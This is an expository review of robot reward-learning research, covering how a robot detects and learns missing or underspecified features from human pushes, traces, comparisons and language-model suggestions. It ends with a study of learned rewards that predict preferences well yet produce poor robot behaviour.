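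That result concerns a learner that has all the relevant features. So does the work of Merker and colleagues, who direct a robot's questions at features that earlier teaching left unclear. Variety helps less when the robot lacks a relevant feature. Once the laptop has moved, people still steer the cup around their bodies, so "avoid the laptop" no longer explains their paths and the robot's confidence falls. The drop reveals that the robot has misunderstood something, but the robot still can't represent the distance between the cup and a person. If two features stay together in every scene the robot meets, confusing them goes undetected but does no harm.

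Pooling demonstrations from people who want different things can itself lower the robot's confidence. If six people want the cup low and six want it away from the laptop, a robot that assumes one shared objective will treat the 12 demonstrations as inconsistent, even if each is perfect. The same happens when one person changes her mind, a case that Bobu and colleagues leave to later work. More demonstrations from the same mixed group won't help, but keeping a separate belief for each person or period might.

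Habits that everyone giving feedback shares are the hardest to correct for. Recruiting people with different habits helps only if they all want the same thing, and the robot would have to assume that they do.

Instructions can supply some of the missing information. If a person is asked to lower the cup and also pushes it sideways, the sideways push is probably a habit. If she pushes straight down when asked, but sideways when the coffee passes close to her, the robot may be missing a feature. This comparison assumes that she pushes the same way when following an instruction as when acting on her own wishes.

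## How can a person teach the robot a feature it lacks?

A sideways push with a low confidence score suggests that the robot lacks a feature, but one push doesn't provide enough information to build it. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020, conference version 2021), Bobu and colleagues have the robot ask for a different kind of input that concerns only the missing feature.

The person guides the arm from a place where the feature is strong to a place where it is weak. To teach "too close to me", she starts with the cup right in front of her and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance. Bobu and colleagues call this movement a feature trace. She has to keep the feature decreasing, more or less, from start to finish, and then do the same from a few other directions and heights. She doesn't have to complete the task or give the feature numerical values.

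### From the push to a new weight

The whole procedure runs as follows.

1. Someone pushes the arm, and the robot estimates its confidence. If the estimate is above a threshold, the robot updates its weights as usual.
2. If the estimate is below the threshold, the robot asks for a set number of traces.
3. It trains a small neural network on them. The network takes raw measurements, such as the positions of the joints and of nearby objects, and returns a value between 0 and 1 for the strength of the feature.
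4. It adds the new feature to its list with a weight of 0.
5. It goes back to the original push, adds up the new feature along the planned and deformed paths, and applies the ordinary update rule.
6. It plans a new path.

Bobu and colleagues use the stricter version of the rule, which changes only one weight. They choose the one whose feature total changed most. In the coffee scene, that weight belongs to the new feature, closeness to her body, so the next path swings away from her and the accidental dip has no effect. If the network had learned the feature perfectly, the teaching risk in this example would fall from 0.89 to 0.

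### Training on three states

The network learns from pairs of states. For two states s and s′, with feature values φ(s) and φ(s′), the probability that s has more of the feature is

P(s > s′) = exp(φ(s)) ÷ (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))).

This has the same form as the Boltzmann model, so it tolerates a person whose hand wanders back a little on the way. Training adjusts the network to make the following loss as small as possible:

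L = −(sum over ordered pairs of log P(s > s′)) − ½ × (sum over matched pairs of log [P(s > s′) × P(s′ > s)]).

An ordered pair consists of two states from the same trace, and the earlier one should have the higher value. A matched pair consists of the starting points of two different traces, or their end points, and both should have the same value.

In an invented trace, the robot records the cup at 10, 30 and 50 cm from the person's body. The untrained network gives these states the values 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4. Training changes them to 1.0, 0.5 and 0.

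| Ordered pair | P before training | Loss before | P after training | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm above 30 cm | 0.40 | 0.913 | 0.62 | 0.474 |
| 10 cm above 50 cm | 0.45 | 0.798 | 0.73 | 0.313 |
| 30 cm above 50 cm | 0.55 | 0.598 | 0.62 | 0.474 |
| Total | | 2.309 | | 1.261 |

For values between 0 and 1, this is the lowest possible total. The middle state gets 0.5 because it is second of three. If the robot had recorded it at 15 cm instead of 30, the loss would still be lowest at 0.5. A single trace therefore fixes the order of the states but not how quickly the feature fades with distance, which the network must learn from other traces that pass through the same region at different points.

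The matched pairs keep the traces on a common scale. Without them, one trace could run from 1.0 to 0.5 and another from 0.5 to 0, although both began right in front of her. Ten traces of 31 states each produce 4,650 ordered pairs but only 90 matched ones. Bobu and colleagues found that this imbalance could leave the starting values far apart, so they repeated each matched pair five times and multiplied its loss by ten, which makes the 90 pairs count about as much as 4,500.

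### What a trace adds to a demonstration

In a good demonstration of the coffee task, the cup never comes near the person, so the robot sees no states where the missing feature is strong. It has to infer from the cup's absence that the space around the person matters. A trace starts in that space, where the feature is strong.

The height, speed and route of a demonstration also reflect how the person trades features off against each other, and the robot learns only that the whole path was better than the alternatives. A trace orders individual states by one feature, and the robot can learn the trade-off later. An average trace has 31 states, which give 465 pairwise comparisons, but the 30 comparisons between neighbouring states imply the other 435.

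Bobu and colleagues suggest that these differences may explain why traces worked better than demonstrations in their experiments, but they did not test each difference separately.

### Six features on a real arm

The researchers first taught the features themselves, on a seven-jointed JACO arm. Four were fairly simple: height above the table, the angle of the cup, distance from a laptop, and distance from a person, with a wider margin in front than at the side. The other two were harder. In one, the laptop was in a position during the test that had not been used in teaching. In the other, the arm had to avoid two objects and, to a lesser extent, the gap between them.

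They recorded 20 traces for each simple feature and 40 for each hard one, then trained networks on random subsets. They compared each network with the true feature at 10,000 positions across the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace. The trained networks did much better than untrained ones (p < 0.0001), and for most features the error fell as the number of traces grew. Four traces were enough for the table and the laptop. For the gap between two objects, the network learned the general shape but missed the detail.

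The next experiment tested whether a learned feature leads to a better objective. In each of three tasks, the robot had two features and lacked a third, which was distance from the laptop, height above the table or distance from the person, depending on the task. One known feature, the cup's angle, didn't matter in any task. The other known feature and the missing one mattered equally.

The alternative was deep inverse reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns the objective directly from raw measurements and full demonstrations. Bobu and colleagues tried to make the comparison fair by giving this network the known features too, choosing varied demonstrations, and training it on more data, since a demonstration contained more states on average than a trace.

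The objective learned from traces was closer to the true one than the objective a deep network learned from the same number of demonstrations, at every amount of data up to ten (p < 0.0001). It kept improving with more traces, whereas the deep network did not consistently improve with more demonstrations. The objective learned from traces also produced better paths on 100 new pairs of start and goal positions (p = 0.0001).

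The set-up still favoured traces. The true objective was a weighted sum with exactly one feature missing, as the method assumes, and the person giving the traces knew how the algorithm worked. Ten demonstrations are also very few for a deep network, and Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the network might not be sensitive to the choice of demonstrations if it had more of them.

### Twelve people teach with a mouse

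The pandemic prevented a study with the real arm, so 12 people taught a simulated one by dragging it with a cursor. Eleven were men, all were between 18 and 30, and all had a technical background. They watched an instruction video, practised on one feature and saw a picture of what the robot had learned from them. Then each gave ten traces for each of three features: the table, the laptop and distance from the person.

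Their features were much closer to the true ones than random networks were (p < 0.0001). They did not differ significantly from the researchers' features (p = 0.0964), but Bobu and colleagues do not take this as proof that the two were equally good. When the researchers added these features to the robot's list and supplied the corrections that set the weights, the resulting objective was still more accurate than the one a deep network learned from expert demonstrations from the real arm (p < 0.0001).

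Several participants said they knew which traces they wanted to give but found it frustrating to give them with a mouse. A real arm might have made this easier, or its weight and seven joints might have caused other problems. The study also didn't test whether people can identify the missing feature, because the researchers told them which one to teach. At home, someone who has just pushed the arm away has to identify the feature herself.

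### What the journal version changed

*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, the longer version from 2022, drops the assumption that the robot already has most of its features. Bobu and colleagues start with no features, teach each one with traces, and then give one to three demonstrations to set the weights. They compared this method with deep inverse reinforcement learning on objectives with one, two and three features.

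When the researchers did the teaching, the learned objectives were again closer to the true ones (p < 0.0001). The advantage in the robot's actual paths was less clear. There was no significant difference over all three tasks, so they excluded the one-feature task, which the deep network could also solve, and then found a significant difference. They report p = 0.0097, but their F statistic, 5.75 with 1 and 397 degrees of freedom, corresponds to about 0.017. The p-value is also harder to trust because they chose the tasks after seeing the first result.

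An objective built entirely from the imperfect features that the 12 participants had taught with traces had no reliable advantage over the deep network's, although one imperfect feature combined with an accurate one had still helped. The deep network had expert data from the real arm, while beginners had taught the features with a mouse. Even so, the result suggests that errors in separately taught features add up, which matters for a robot that gains a new feature each time somebody corrects it.

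The paper therefore raises the question of when a robot should reject a feature it has just learned. One suggestion is to estimate confidence again with the new feature included. In the coffee scene, the confidence estimate for the original push was about 1. If closeness to her body depends only on sideways movement, she wasted just 0.04 of her squared effort of 1.00, and the estimate rises to 2 ÷ (2 × 0.04) = 25. If the estimate stayed near 1, that would show that the traces had not taught the robot the feature that explains her push.

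Bobu and colleagues leave this check to future work, and it could miss some mistakes. A feature for distance from a plate in front of her would explain the push nearly as well as one for distance from her body. They also suggest showing the person the learned feature, or some paths that follow from it, and letting her decide.

### What has to be in place first

The robot asks for traces only when its confidence drops. It therefore never asks when it is falsely confident, and a clumsy push can make it request a feature it already has. The published procedure has no step for the person to say that nothing is missing. In the experiments, the researchers decided in advance which feature the robot lacked, so the teaching results don't show how often the robot would ask at the right time.

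The person must also know which feature is missing and be able to show it with the arm. Bobu and colleagues assume she knows, because her own push prompted the request. That is reasonable for a deliberate push, but not for an accidental bump. Even when she knows, the feature can be hard to show. Bobu and colleagues mention that comfort is too abstract to trace and that strict limits are awkward because they have no gradual decline to follow. Slowing down near objects is also hard to show.

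Traces also begin in the situations the person wants the robot to avoid. To teach the arm to keep a cup upright, the researchers started with the cup upside down, and to teach it about the laptop, they held the cup directly above the keyboard. Neither is safe with a full cup. Ngui and colleagues instead record traces in extended reality, where the person moves a virtual arm that can't spill or break anything.

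Finally, the robot's measurements have to contain the feature. The network in these experiments received the positions of the joints and objects and the orientation of the robot's hand. Bobu and colleagues supplied the object positions instead of having a camera find them. If these measurements didn't include the position of the person at the table, her traces could teach the robot only to avoid a fixed part of the room, even after she moved her chair. The measurements also don't include properties such as the fragility of a vase.

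Adding more measurements can also make a feature harder to learn. As the arm moves away from a laptop, its wrist may turn, and with only a few traces the network can learn the turn instead of the intended feature. Bobu and colleagues had trouble training on positions and orientation together, so for their main results they chose one or the other for each feature. They also tried choosing automatically, by training a network on each group of measurements and keeping the group whose network better predicted held-out traces. This method picked the right group in about 85% of experiments, and when it picked the wrong one, the learned feature was worse. They suggest that the robot could ask the person which group matters.

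### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

Traces of the arm are also ambiguous when two objects stand close together. Ngui and colleagues put a cup beside a laptop and tried to teach a simulated arm to avoid only the laptop. Every trace that led away from the laptop also led away from the cup. All four networks they tested learned to avoid the area where both objects had stood, rather than the laptop alone.

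Their 2026 method, FERRET, lets the person edit the scene. The robot repeats the same motion while she moves the laptop out of its way. Since only the laptop has moved, the arm's speed, posture and path length can't explain the edit. One of their networks describes each object by its position relative to the robot's hand, so moving the laptop 10 cm to the left gives it the same input as moving the hand 10 cm to the right, and it can learn from either kind of trace. With scene edits, this network learned a laptop feature close to the true one. The original trace-learning network could not link the feature to the laptop, because its input contained too little information about the scene.

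The new networks also receive labels for each object, such as whether it is open, hot or fragile. In another test, the robot had to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup. The original network has no input for whether a cup is open, so it learned the same feature for open and closed cups. Two of the new networks came close to zero error for the closed cup.

FERRET teaches the robot a missing feature but doesn't detect that it is missing, so a person has to decide when to give traces. Designers still have to specify the labels by hand. For example, the robot can learn to be careful around fragile things only if someone has already marked which things are fragile. The researchers generated all the traces themselves and haven't yet studied whether other people would find it natural to move the laptop when the robot made the mistake.

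### Asking which paths are alike

Some people may be unable to break down what they care about into features they can teach one by one. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) make the task easier by showing a person three paths and asking which two are most similar. Someone who cares about whether a path stays low and far from the laptop will pair two paths that do both, even if they look quite different on the screen.

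A neural network then turns each path into a short list of numbers, which serve as its features. If A and B are the two similar paths and C is the odd one out, the loss is

max(d(A, B) − d(A, C) + margin, 0),

where d is the squared distance between two lists. The loss is zero once A is closer to B than to C by at least the margin. The researchers add the same expression with A and B exchanged. Afterwards, the robot learns each person's objective from choices between pairs of paths, using the shared features.

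In simulation, these features led to more accurate objectives than features learned without human input or from people's preferences alone. In a user study, the improvement was significant but much smaller. Bobu and colleagues think this is partly because robot motions are hard to judge on a screen. Some participants also struggled to weigh the features against each other, so their answers may have reflected what they preferred as well as what they found similar.

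Similarity questions don't detect a missing feature either. The robot asks them before it learns anyone's objective, to build a set of features all at once. The answers can reveal that distance from a person matters even if nobody thinks to mention it, but only if the paths shown differ in that distance.

### Letting a language model name the feature

The questions in *Robots That Know What to Ask* concern features already on the robot's list, but language models can propose new features. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called ALGAE that needs no traces. The robot gives a language model, GPT-4o, a description of the task, the person's demonstration and the best path under the robot's current objective, then asks which feature most probably explains the difference between the two paths. The model names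 one and writes the code to calculate it from the robot's measurements. The robot then learns new weights from the demonstration and, if its path still doesn't match, asks the model for another feature.

ALGAE scored 0.90 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible path) to 1 (the best) with a simulated arm that had lacked the laptop feature and had to reach new goals. It scored between 0.99 and 1.00 in three small grid worlds.

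Peng and colleagues say that ALGAE can recognise when features are missing. It tests for this by comparing the robot's path with the demonstration after each round. In the simulations, however, the test measured the difference using the true features, including those the robot lacked, which a robot in a home couldn't do. They say that ideally the person would judge whether the robot now behaves as she wants, in which case she would be detecting the missing features herself.

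In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a person watches the robot's path and types a correction, such as a warning not to spill coffee on the laptop. GPT-4o checks whether the robot's existing features cover the correction and adds a new feature if they don't. It can also broaden a feature, for example from laptops to all electronic devices, and remove features that seem irrelevant.

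The researchers tested this method, FLEX, against ALGAE in seven grid-world situations. When the only fault was a missing feature, both methods scored 1.00. When the robot had to broaden a feature that was too narrow, FLEX scored 0.91 and ALGAE 0.59. In a study with 12 people who corrected a simulated arm, participants also rated FLEX higher for avoiding unintended consequences (p = 0.047). They could see the path they were supposed to teach next to the robot's own, which made the fault easier to name than it would be in everyday use at home.

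FLEX partly detects missing features, since it checks each correction against the features the robot has, but only after someone has noticed a problem and described it. It also doesn't account for how much a feature matters. If the robot already has the laptop feature, a request to stay "even further" from the laptop adds nothing, and the robot has to learn the feature's weight from demonstrations.

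Its main weakness is that the new features depend on a language model using common sense to guess what a person means. The paper reports that this works for widely held preferences but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones. A language model can guess that someone wants coffee kept away from electronics, because most people do. It has much less information to work from when someone wants the cup carried on her left because she hears badly on that side, and the robot would need her to explain the reason or guide the arm herself.

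## What if the robot has the feature but the teaching did not cover it?

Suppose the robot now has a feature for the distance between the cup and the person's body, either because she guided the arm through some traces or because a language model wrote the code. Its features now cover everything she cares about, but it can still learn the wrong objective because it has to work out from her pushes and demonstrations how much each feature matters to her. A push can change features she meant to leave alone, and a demonstration can neglect features she cares about.

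### One push, one feature

The stricter, one-feature version of the learning rule comes from a 2018 paper by Bajcsy and colleagues. *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018), a news item from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), reprints the paper's summary.

Losey and colleagues explain how the robot chooses which feature to update. For each feature i, it could work out how the feature totals would change if it adjusted only that feature's weight and planned again. Call this direction Jᵢ. Someone who wants to correct only feature i should change the totals in roughly that direction, so the model is

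P(ΔΦ | i) ∝ exp(|Jᵢ · ΔΦ|),

where ΔΦ is the change in the totals that the push produced. Computing Jᵢ takes too long while the arm is moving. Losey and colleagues therefore assume that changing a weight mainly affects that feature's own total. The robot then only has to find the feature whose total changed most, after scaling all the features to be equally sensitive. The person can correct a different feature a moment later.

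An invented example with a step size of 0.5 shows when this helps. The robot has features for the cup's height and tilt, and both count as costs.

| What the person meant | Change in height total | Change in tilt total | Ordinary rule: height weight, tilt weight | One-feature rule: height weight, tilt weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the cup (small slip) | −0.30 | +0.10 | +0.15, −0.05 | +0.15, 0 |
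| Lower the cup (large slip) | −0.20 | +0.30 | +0.10, −0.15 | 0, −0.15 |
| Lower the cup and straighten it | −0.30 | −0.20 | +0.15, +0.10 | +0.15, 0 |

The one-feature rule keeps the robot from learning from an unintended tilt when the tilt is small. If the cup tilts more than it drops, the robot learns only from the accidental tilt. If the person meant to make both changes, the robot ignores one, and she has to push again to teach the other.

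A simulated person who wanted the cup lower also tended to pull it towards her body by mistake. She had to correct the robot in 5.24 time steps on average under the ordinary rule and 3.56 under the one-feature rule. When the simulated person made no mistakes, the robot behaved the same under both rules.

Losey and colleagues also report a study in which 12 people corrected a real robot arm carrying a cup. In one task, only the robot's weight on distance to the table was wrong. In the other, its weight on the cup's angle was also wrong.

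| Result of the one-feature rule, compared with the ordinary rule | Only table weight wrong | Table and angle weights wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between learned and correct weights | No significant difference | Better (p < 0.0001) |
| Error in table distance on the final learned path | Larger (p < 0.001) | Smaller (p < 0.0001) |
| Error in cup angle on the final learned path | Smaller | Smaller |
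| Weight updates in the wrong direction | Fewer | Fewer |

The one-feature rule did best when people had two things to correct, which is where one might expect it to do worst. The participants knew which rule the robot was using and how it worked, so they may have split their corrections into separate pushes. Someone who didn't know the rule might push for both changes at once and get only one of them.

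The measured drawback appeared in the simpler task, where the robot ended up with a less accurate table distance. Losey and colleagues call this surprising. A likely cause is a large slip like the one in the invented example. Whenever a downward push tilts the cup more than it lowers it, the one-feature rule discards the correction to height.

People rated the one-feature robot as less likely to learn something they then had to undo (p < 0.01). But they didn't push significantly less, and the paths the arm followed did not differ significantly in regret overall. The rule mainly improved what the robot had learned by the end of the task.

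### Indifferent, or attending to something else?

Choosing one feature per push prevents the robot from learning too much from an accident. With demonstrations, the robot can learn too little about a feature the person cares about, because her teaching hardly shows it.

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, published in May 2026, Helena Merker, Nick Walker and Andreea Bobu give the example of someone guiding a robot arm with a coffee cup across a cluttered table. She doesn't want coffee near a laptop, but it is hard to manage everything at once. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, and her paths pass the laptop at varying distances. The robot has a feature for distance to the laptop, but it can't tell from her paths whether she is indifferent to that distance or was attending to something else. Distance to the laptop is an underspecified feature, meaning that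 the robot has it but her teaching gave too little information about it.

Because she was careful about some features and careless about others, the researchers give each feature its own β. Written with costs, the model is

P(path | θ, β) ∝ exp(−(β₁θ₁Φ₁ + β₂θ₂Φ₂ + … + βₖθₖΦₖ)).

θᵢ still measures how much feature i matters to her, and βᵢ now measures how reliably her demonstrations reflect it. Suppose she can take one of two paths that differ only in their laptop cost, which is 0 for the far path and 1 for the near one. The table gives the probability that she takes the far path.

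| How much the laptop matters to her (θ) | She neglects it (β = 0) | She attends to it (β = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 88% |
| 3 | 50% | 99.8% |

If she takes each path half the time, four of the six cells fit equally well. When β is zero, θ drops out of the formula, so every value of θ predicts the same behaviour. More demonstrations of the same kind would make the 50% estimate more precise, but the robot still could not tell which cell is right.

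Fixing the length of θ was enough to separate it from a single β. This no longer works when each feature has its own β, because the robot can double any βᵢ and halve θᵢ without changing a prediction, then rescale the other pairs to restore the length of θ. To avoid this problem, the method uses the demonstrations only to sort the features into those the teacher attended to and those she may have neglected, not to estimate exact values of β. It then asks her about the features she may have neglected.

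### Looking for features that vary too much

The sorting relies on variance. Someone careful to keep the cup upright will produce nearly the same total tilt in every demonstration, while a feature she ignores will vary. But different features naturally vary by different amounts, so the robot needs to know how much variance to expect from each.

The researchers get this from simulation. Four features give 16 combinations of attended and neglected features. For each combination, they simulate a demonstrator with a β of 80 for the attended features and 0 for the rest, and generate 20 demonstrations. They repeatedly draw ten of these and calculate each feature's variance. This gives two curves per feature, one for the variances to expect when people attend to it and one for when they don't.

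The robot compares the real variances with these curves. In an invented example, the robot starts from even odds, and the ratio in the second column is the height of the "neglected" curve divided by that of the "attended" curve.

| Feature | Ratio | Probability that she neglected it |
|---|---|---|
| Cup angle | 0.1 | 9% |
| Distance to table | 0.4 | 29% |
| Distance to person | 0.2 | 17% |
| Distance to laptop | 6 | 86% |

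The robot compares whole sets of features and chooses the most probable one. In this case it chooses the laptop alone, at 46%, over the laptop and table together, the next most probable set at 19%. It will ask only about the laptop, even though there is a 54% chance that this set is wrong. The calculation also assumes that the variances are independent, which the researchers acknowledge is often untrue.

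Irrelevant features vary widely too, since people don't try to keep a constant distance from a fork. Asking about them would waste the person's time, and each extra feature doubles the number of sets to compare, so eight features give 256. The researchers therefore use a language model, GPT-5.2, as a source of common sense. They describe the task, list the features and ask whether a typical person would consider each one necessary. The robot drops any feature for which the answer is no.

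The prompt also includes an instruction to answer no when it is unclear whether a feature matters. This keeps the list short, but the robot may never ask about a person's unusual preference, even though it has the right feature and her demonstrations were poor.

The variance test can also miss a neglected feature that happened to stay constant. If the laptop is in a far corner, or if the easiest way to move the arm always passes 10 cm from it, her paths will all have similar laptop totals. The robot may then conclude that she was attending to the laptop. The paper lists features that stay constant during teaching as a cause of underspecification, but its test is designed to detect high variance.

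### Asking again, and weighting the answers

Once it has chosen the features, the robot tells the person teaching it that it is uncertain how to handle them, for example distance to the laptop, and asks for a few demonstrations that focus on that feature. If the laptop matters to her, she can now show that. If it doesn't, her new paths should vary as much as before, and the robot has better grounds for giving the feature a weight near zero. The researchers suggest that a later version could first ask whether the feature matters at all.

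The robot then learns from the old and new demonstrations together, but with different values of β.

| Demonstrations | β for distance to laptop | β for the other features |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Low | High |
| Requested | High | Low |

The robot looks for one set of weights θ that makes both the original and the requested paths probable. With a low β for the laptop, the original paths no longer count as strong evidence that the person doesn't mind coffee near it. In the requested paths, she is concentrating on the laptop and may let the cup tilt, so the robot gives the tilt little weight as evidence. The researchers choose the high and low values of β by testing them on simulated people.

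The first test of the whole method was in simulation. A simulated person gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, then up to five more on request. The score was the average true reward of the 20 test paths that the learned objective ranked highest, scaled by the range of rewards in the test set. When one feature was underspecified, the robot recovered the correct objective faster than robots that asked about random features, and it came close to a robot that knew which feature the person had neglected. When two features were underspecified, the size of this advantage depended on which two.

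The method had little room to improve on distance to the table, because simulated people who attended to the other three features happened to keep the cup low as well. So neglecting a feature doesn't always lead to bad behaviour. The simulation also suited the method, since the simulated people followed the same model of attention that the robot used to interpret them.

### What the request added on a real arm

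Twelve people then guided a real Franka arm carrying a mug. They knew all four goals: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and stay away from the laptop and from people. In each of two tasks, the robot's training data did not adequately cover one feature, either distance to the laptop or distance to a person. Before asking for three demonstrations, the robot either gave no information, showed the path it would currently take, or named the poorly covered feature. When it named a feature, it was always the right one, so the study tested the request and the weighting but not the detection step.

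| What people received | Weighting of demonstrations | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| No information | Equal | −0.018 |
| The robot's current path | Equal | −0.016 |
| The name of the feature | By attention | +0.021 |
| The name of the feature | Equal | −0.017 |

Naming the feature and weighting by attention did significantly better than either alternative (p < 0.001 for both comparisons), though the gain of 0.021 is small on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the gain came from the weighting. Without the weighting, the demonstrations people gave after hearing the feature's name were no more useful than the others. When the researchers applied the same weighting to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant (p ≥ 0.183).

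They argue, reasonably, that this last comparison is unfair to their method, because a robot should not assume that people attended to a feature unless it has told them to. After seeing the robot's path, people often misjudged which feature was the problem, but most of those who were told its name reported emphasising it. Their paths also became less consistent on the other features, as the weighting assumes.

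People who were told which feature the robot was uncertain about were still unsure what to demonstrate. Some took "uncertain about distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance, and others moved the mug as far away as they could. People's average distances from the named object varied more as a result. For distance to a person, the standard deviation of these averages rose from 0.022 with no information to 0.099 when the feature was named. A robot that pooled people's demonstrations could mistake this disagreement for a sign that they had ignored the feature.

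The request didn't significantly reduce workload. Five people preferred hearing the feature's name, five preferred seeing the robot's path and two preferred no information.

### Choosing between two paths

Asking for more demonstrations means relying on someone who has already had trouble demonstrating the feature. In an October 2026 follow-up, Merker and colleagues have the robot show the person two paths and ask which she prefers. She no longer has to move the arm, and the robot can choose pairs that differ in the feature it needs to learn about.

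Comparisons don't automatically solve the problem, because in the standard approach the robot starts from the belief it formed from her demonstrations, including the mistakes. Suppose the correct laptop weight is 0.6, but her careless demonstrations led the robot to estimate 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The correct weight is ten standard deviations from that estimate, so the robot will use its first questions to overcome its false certainty.

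In the follow-up, Merker and colleagues summarise the robot's belief about the weights as a bell curve in several dimensions. They then replace this belief with a three-part prior by editing the curve group by group, using the groups found by the variance test and the language model.

| Group of features | Centre of the new belief | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Well covered by the demonstrations | As learned | As learned |
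| Underspecified | 0 | None: every allowed weight is equally likely |
| Irrelevant | 0 | Similar to the well-covered features, but lower if the language model was less sure |

The measure of the language model's confidence is how often it labels a feature irrelevant when asked about that feature ten times.

The robot then picks the question whose answer should give it the most information about the weights. If she would choose the upright cup with 90% probability under every plausible set of weights, asking about tilt gives it no information. If she would choose the path far from the laptop with 90% probability under half of those sets, and the near path with 90% probability under the other half, her answer gives it about 0.53 bits. The new prior is uncertain mainly about the underspecified features, so the robot asks about those without needing a separate rule.

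The robot can also tell her which feature to focus on. When it interprets her choice, it sets β to zero for every other feature, as though she had compared the paths only on the one it named.

In simulation, Merker and colleagues tested 20 combinations of scene and underspecified features, using the coffee table and a kitchen where the arm carried a sharp utensil past a stove and a person. On average, the new prior scored 13.0% higher than the standard approach after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The often-quoted best figure, 30.8%, comes from a single combination after four questions, when the demonstrations did not cover the utensil's distance from the person or whether it pointed at them. A version that corrected only the irrelevant features scored between the two approaches, which suggests that much of the gain came from discarding misleading evidence about the underspecified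 features.

If the variance test wrongly labels a well-taught feature as underspecified, the robot discards the evidence for a correct weight and has to relearn that weight from the comparisons.

Telling people what to focus on also had a drawback in the simulations. With one underspecified feature, scores rose over the first few questions and then fell. Answers that consider only the laptop teach the robot that the person wants distance from it, but not how much height or tilt she would give up for that distance. The method limits the length of the weight vector, so as the laptop weight grows, the others have to shrink. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus as the robot becomes more certain, but leave this to future work.

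### Ten questions on a screen

Another 12 people tested the comparisons in a simulated coffee scene. Each person answered ten questions per task under all four combinations of prior (old or new) and instruction (told what to focus on or not). The new prior and the instruction each improved the learned objective (p < 0.001 for both), by similar amounts when alone, and the gain from combining them was larger than the sum of their separate gains (p = 0.002). The questions stopped at ten, so it is unclear whether the drop seen in simulation after many focused answers would also occur with real people.

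The instruction made the questions easier to answer (p = 0.002) and lowered the average workload from about 25 to about 17 on a 100-point scale. Still, some participants disliked it. One wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the rest, a trade-off that focused answers leave out.

In this study, the method had two advantages that it wouldn't have in a household robot. The starting demonstrations came from a simulated person who completely ignored one feature, and the robot received the correct grouping of features instead of having to infer it. As in the study with the Franka arm, the results therefore provide little evidence of how well the robot finds the problem by itself.

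Merker and colleagues also compared their participants' workload with that of the people who gave demonstrations by guiding the real arm in the earlier study. Physical demand was much lower for comparisons, at 3.8 against 31.7 out of 100 (p = 0.002), but overall workload was not significantly lower (p = 0.205). They did not test how accurately the two methods recover an objective from the same people, so comparisons may not teach the robot any better than new demonstrations.

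### When the list is incomplete after all

Both 2026 methods assume that the robot's candidate list contains every relevant feature, and the language model in these experiments only removes features from it.

Suppose the robot has no feature for the cup's distance from the person teaching it. In her demonstrations, she steers the cup around herself but passes the laptop at varying distances. The robot therefore treats distance from the laptop as underspecified and asks her to compare two paths, one close to both her and the laptop and one well away from both. She chooses the second because she doesn't want hot coffee near her. Even if the robot has told her to think about the laptop, she may still consider how close the cup comes to her.

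The robot then attributes her choice to the laptop, as it did with some of the demonstrations in the 2020 study. The new prior makes this mistake easier because it has erased whatever the demonstrations taught the robot about how much weight to give the laptop, leaving nothing to counteract the false evidence. Neither method includes a check, such as situational confidence, on whether the whole list of features explains her choices.

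## Do larger learned models remove the problem?

Every method so far has used a list of features, which may be incomplete. A neural network that takes camera images as input doesn't need such a list. If the person at the table is in the picture, the network can in principle compute how far the cup is from her body, along with many other quantities that no designer thought of. The robot's hypothesis space then includes the objective she has in mind, and nobody has to name the feature, trace it with the arm or ask a language model to propose it.

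The images still have to show what matters to her, and they can't show that she hears badly on one side. A robot with such a large hypothesis space also needs more examples and loses much of the warning it got from low confidence.

### An objective for every path

In the earlier example with three possible paths, the person demonstrated path C, and the robot's situational confidence dropped because neither of its objectives, "stay low" and "avoid the laptop", explained that path.

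We can add a third objective, made to fit her demonstration, that penalises the squared distance between each waypoint and the matching waypoint of path C. Path C has a penalty of 0 and, with suitable scaling, the other two paths each have a penalty of 1. The table shows the robot's belief after five demonstrations of C, starting from equal probabilities.

| β | Belief with the two original objectives | Belief with the fitted objective added |
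|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89% | 1% |
| 1 | 11% | 6% |
| 10 | 0% | 93% |

The robot has gone from doubt to near certainty, although it knows no more about what she wants. If she moves her chair, the fitted objective will still favour path C. The robot can no longer learn anything about β from a single demonstration, because each of the three paths is now best under exactly one objective.

Making the fitted objective less likely at the start only delays the problem. If it starts a thousand times less likely than each of the others, its probability rises to 12% after five demonstrations and 98% after ten.

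A network that takes the arm's position and the time as inputs can represent a penalty like this for any path. Pushes have the same weakness, because a flexible enough network can represent a feature that changes fastest in exactly the direction the person pushed. The person wasted no effort as measured by that feature, so β̂ has no upper limit.

The usual safeguard is to test a learned objective on examples it was not fitted to. The penalty built around path C would fail this test as soon as she demonstrated the task from a different shelf, but other wrong objectives can pass it.

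### Good predictions and bad behaviour

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) trained neural networks to predict which of two simulated robot paths was better. For each task, an expert controller acted at random 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the time, producing 324 paths of varying quality and 52,326 possible pairs. The true reward determined which path in each pair was better, so the answers contained no human error. The networks' inputs also contained all the information needed to reconstruct that reward.

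The researchers then trained one controller to maximise the learned reward and another to maximise the true one.

| Task | Unseen comparisons predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward | Score under the learned reward: first controller, second controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move an arm's tip to a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 45.0, 3.4 |
| Feed a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 277.2, 124.0 |
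| Scratch an itch on a person's arm | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | 16.6, 10.3 |

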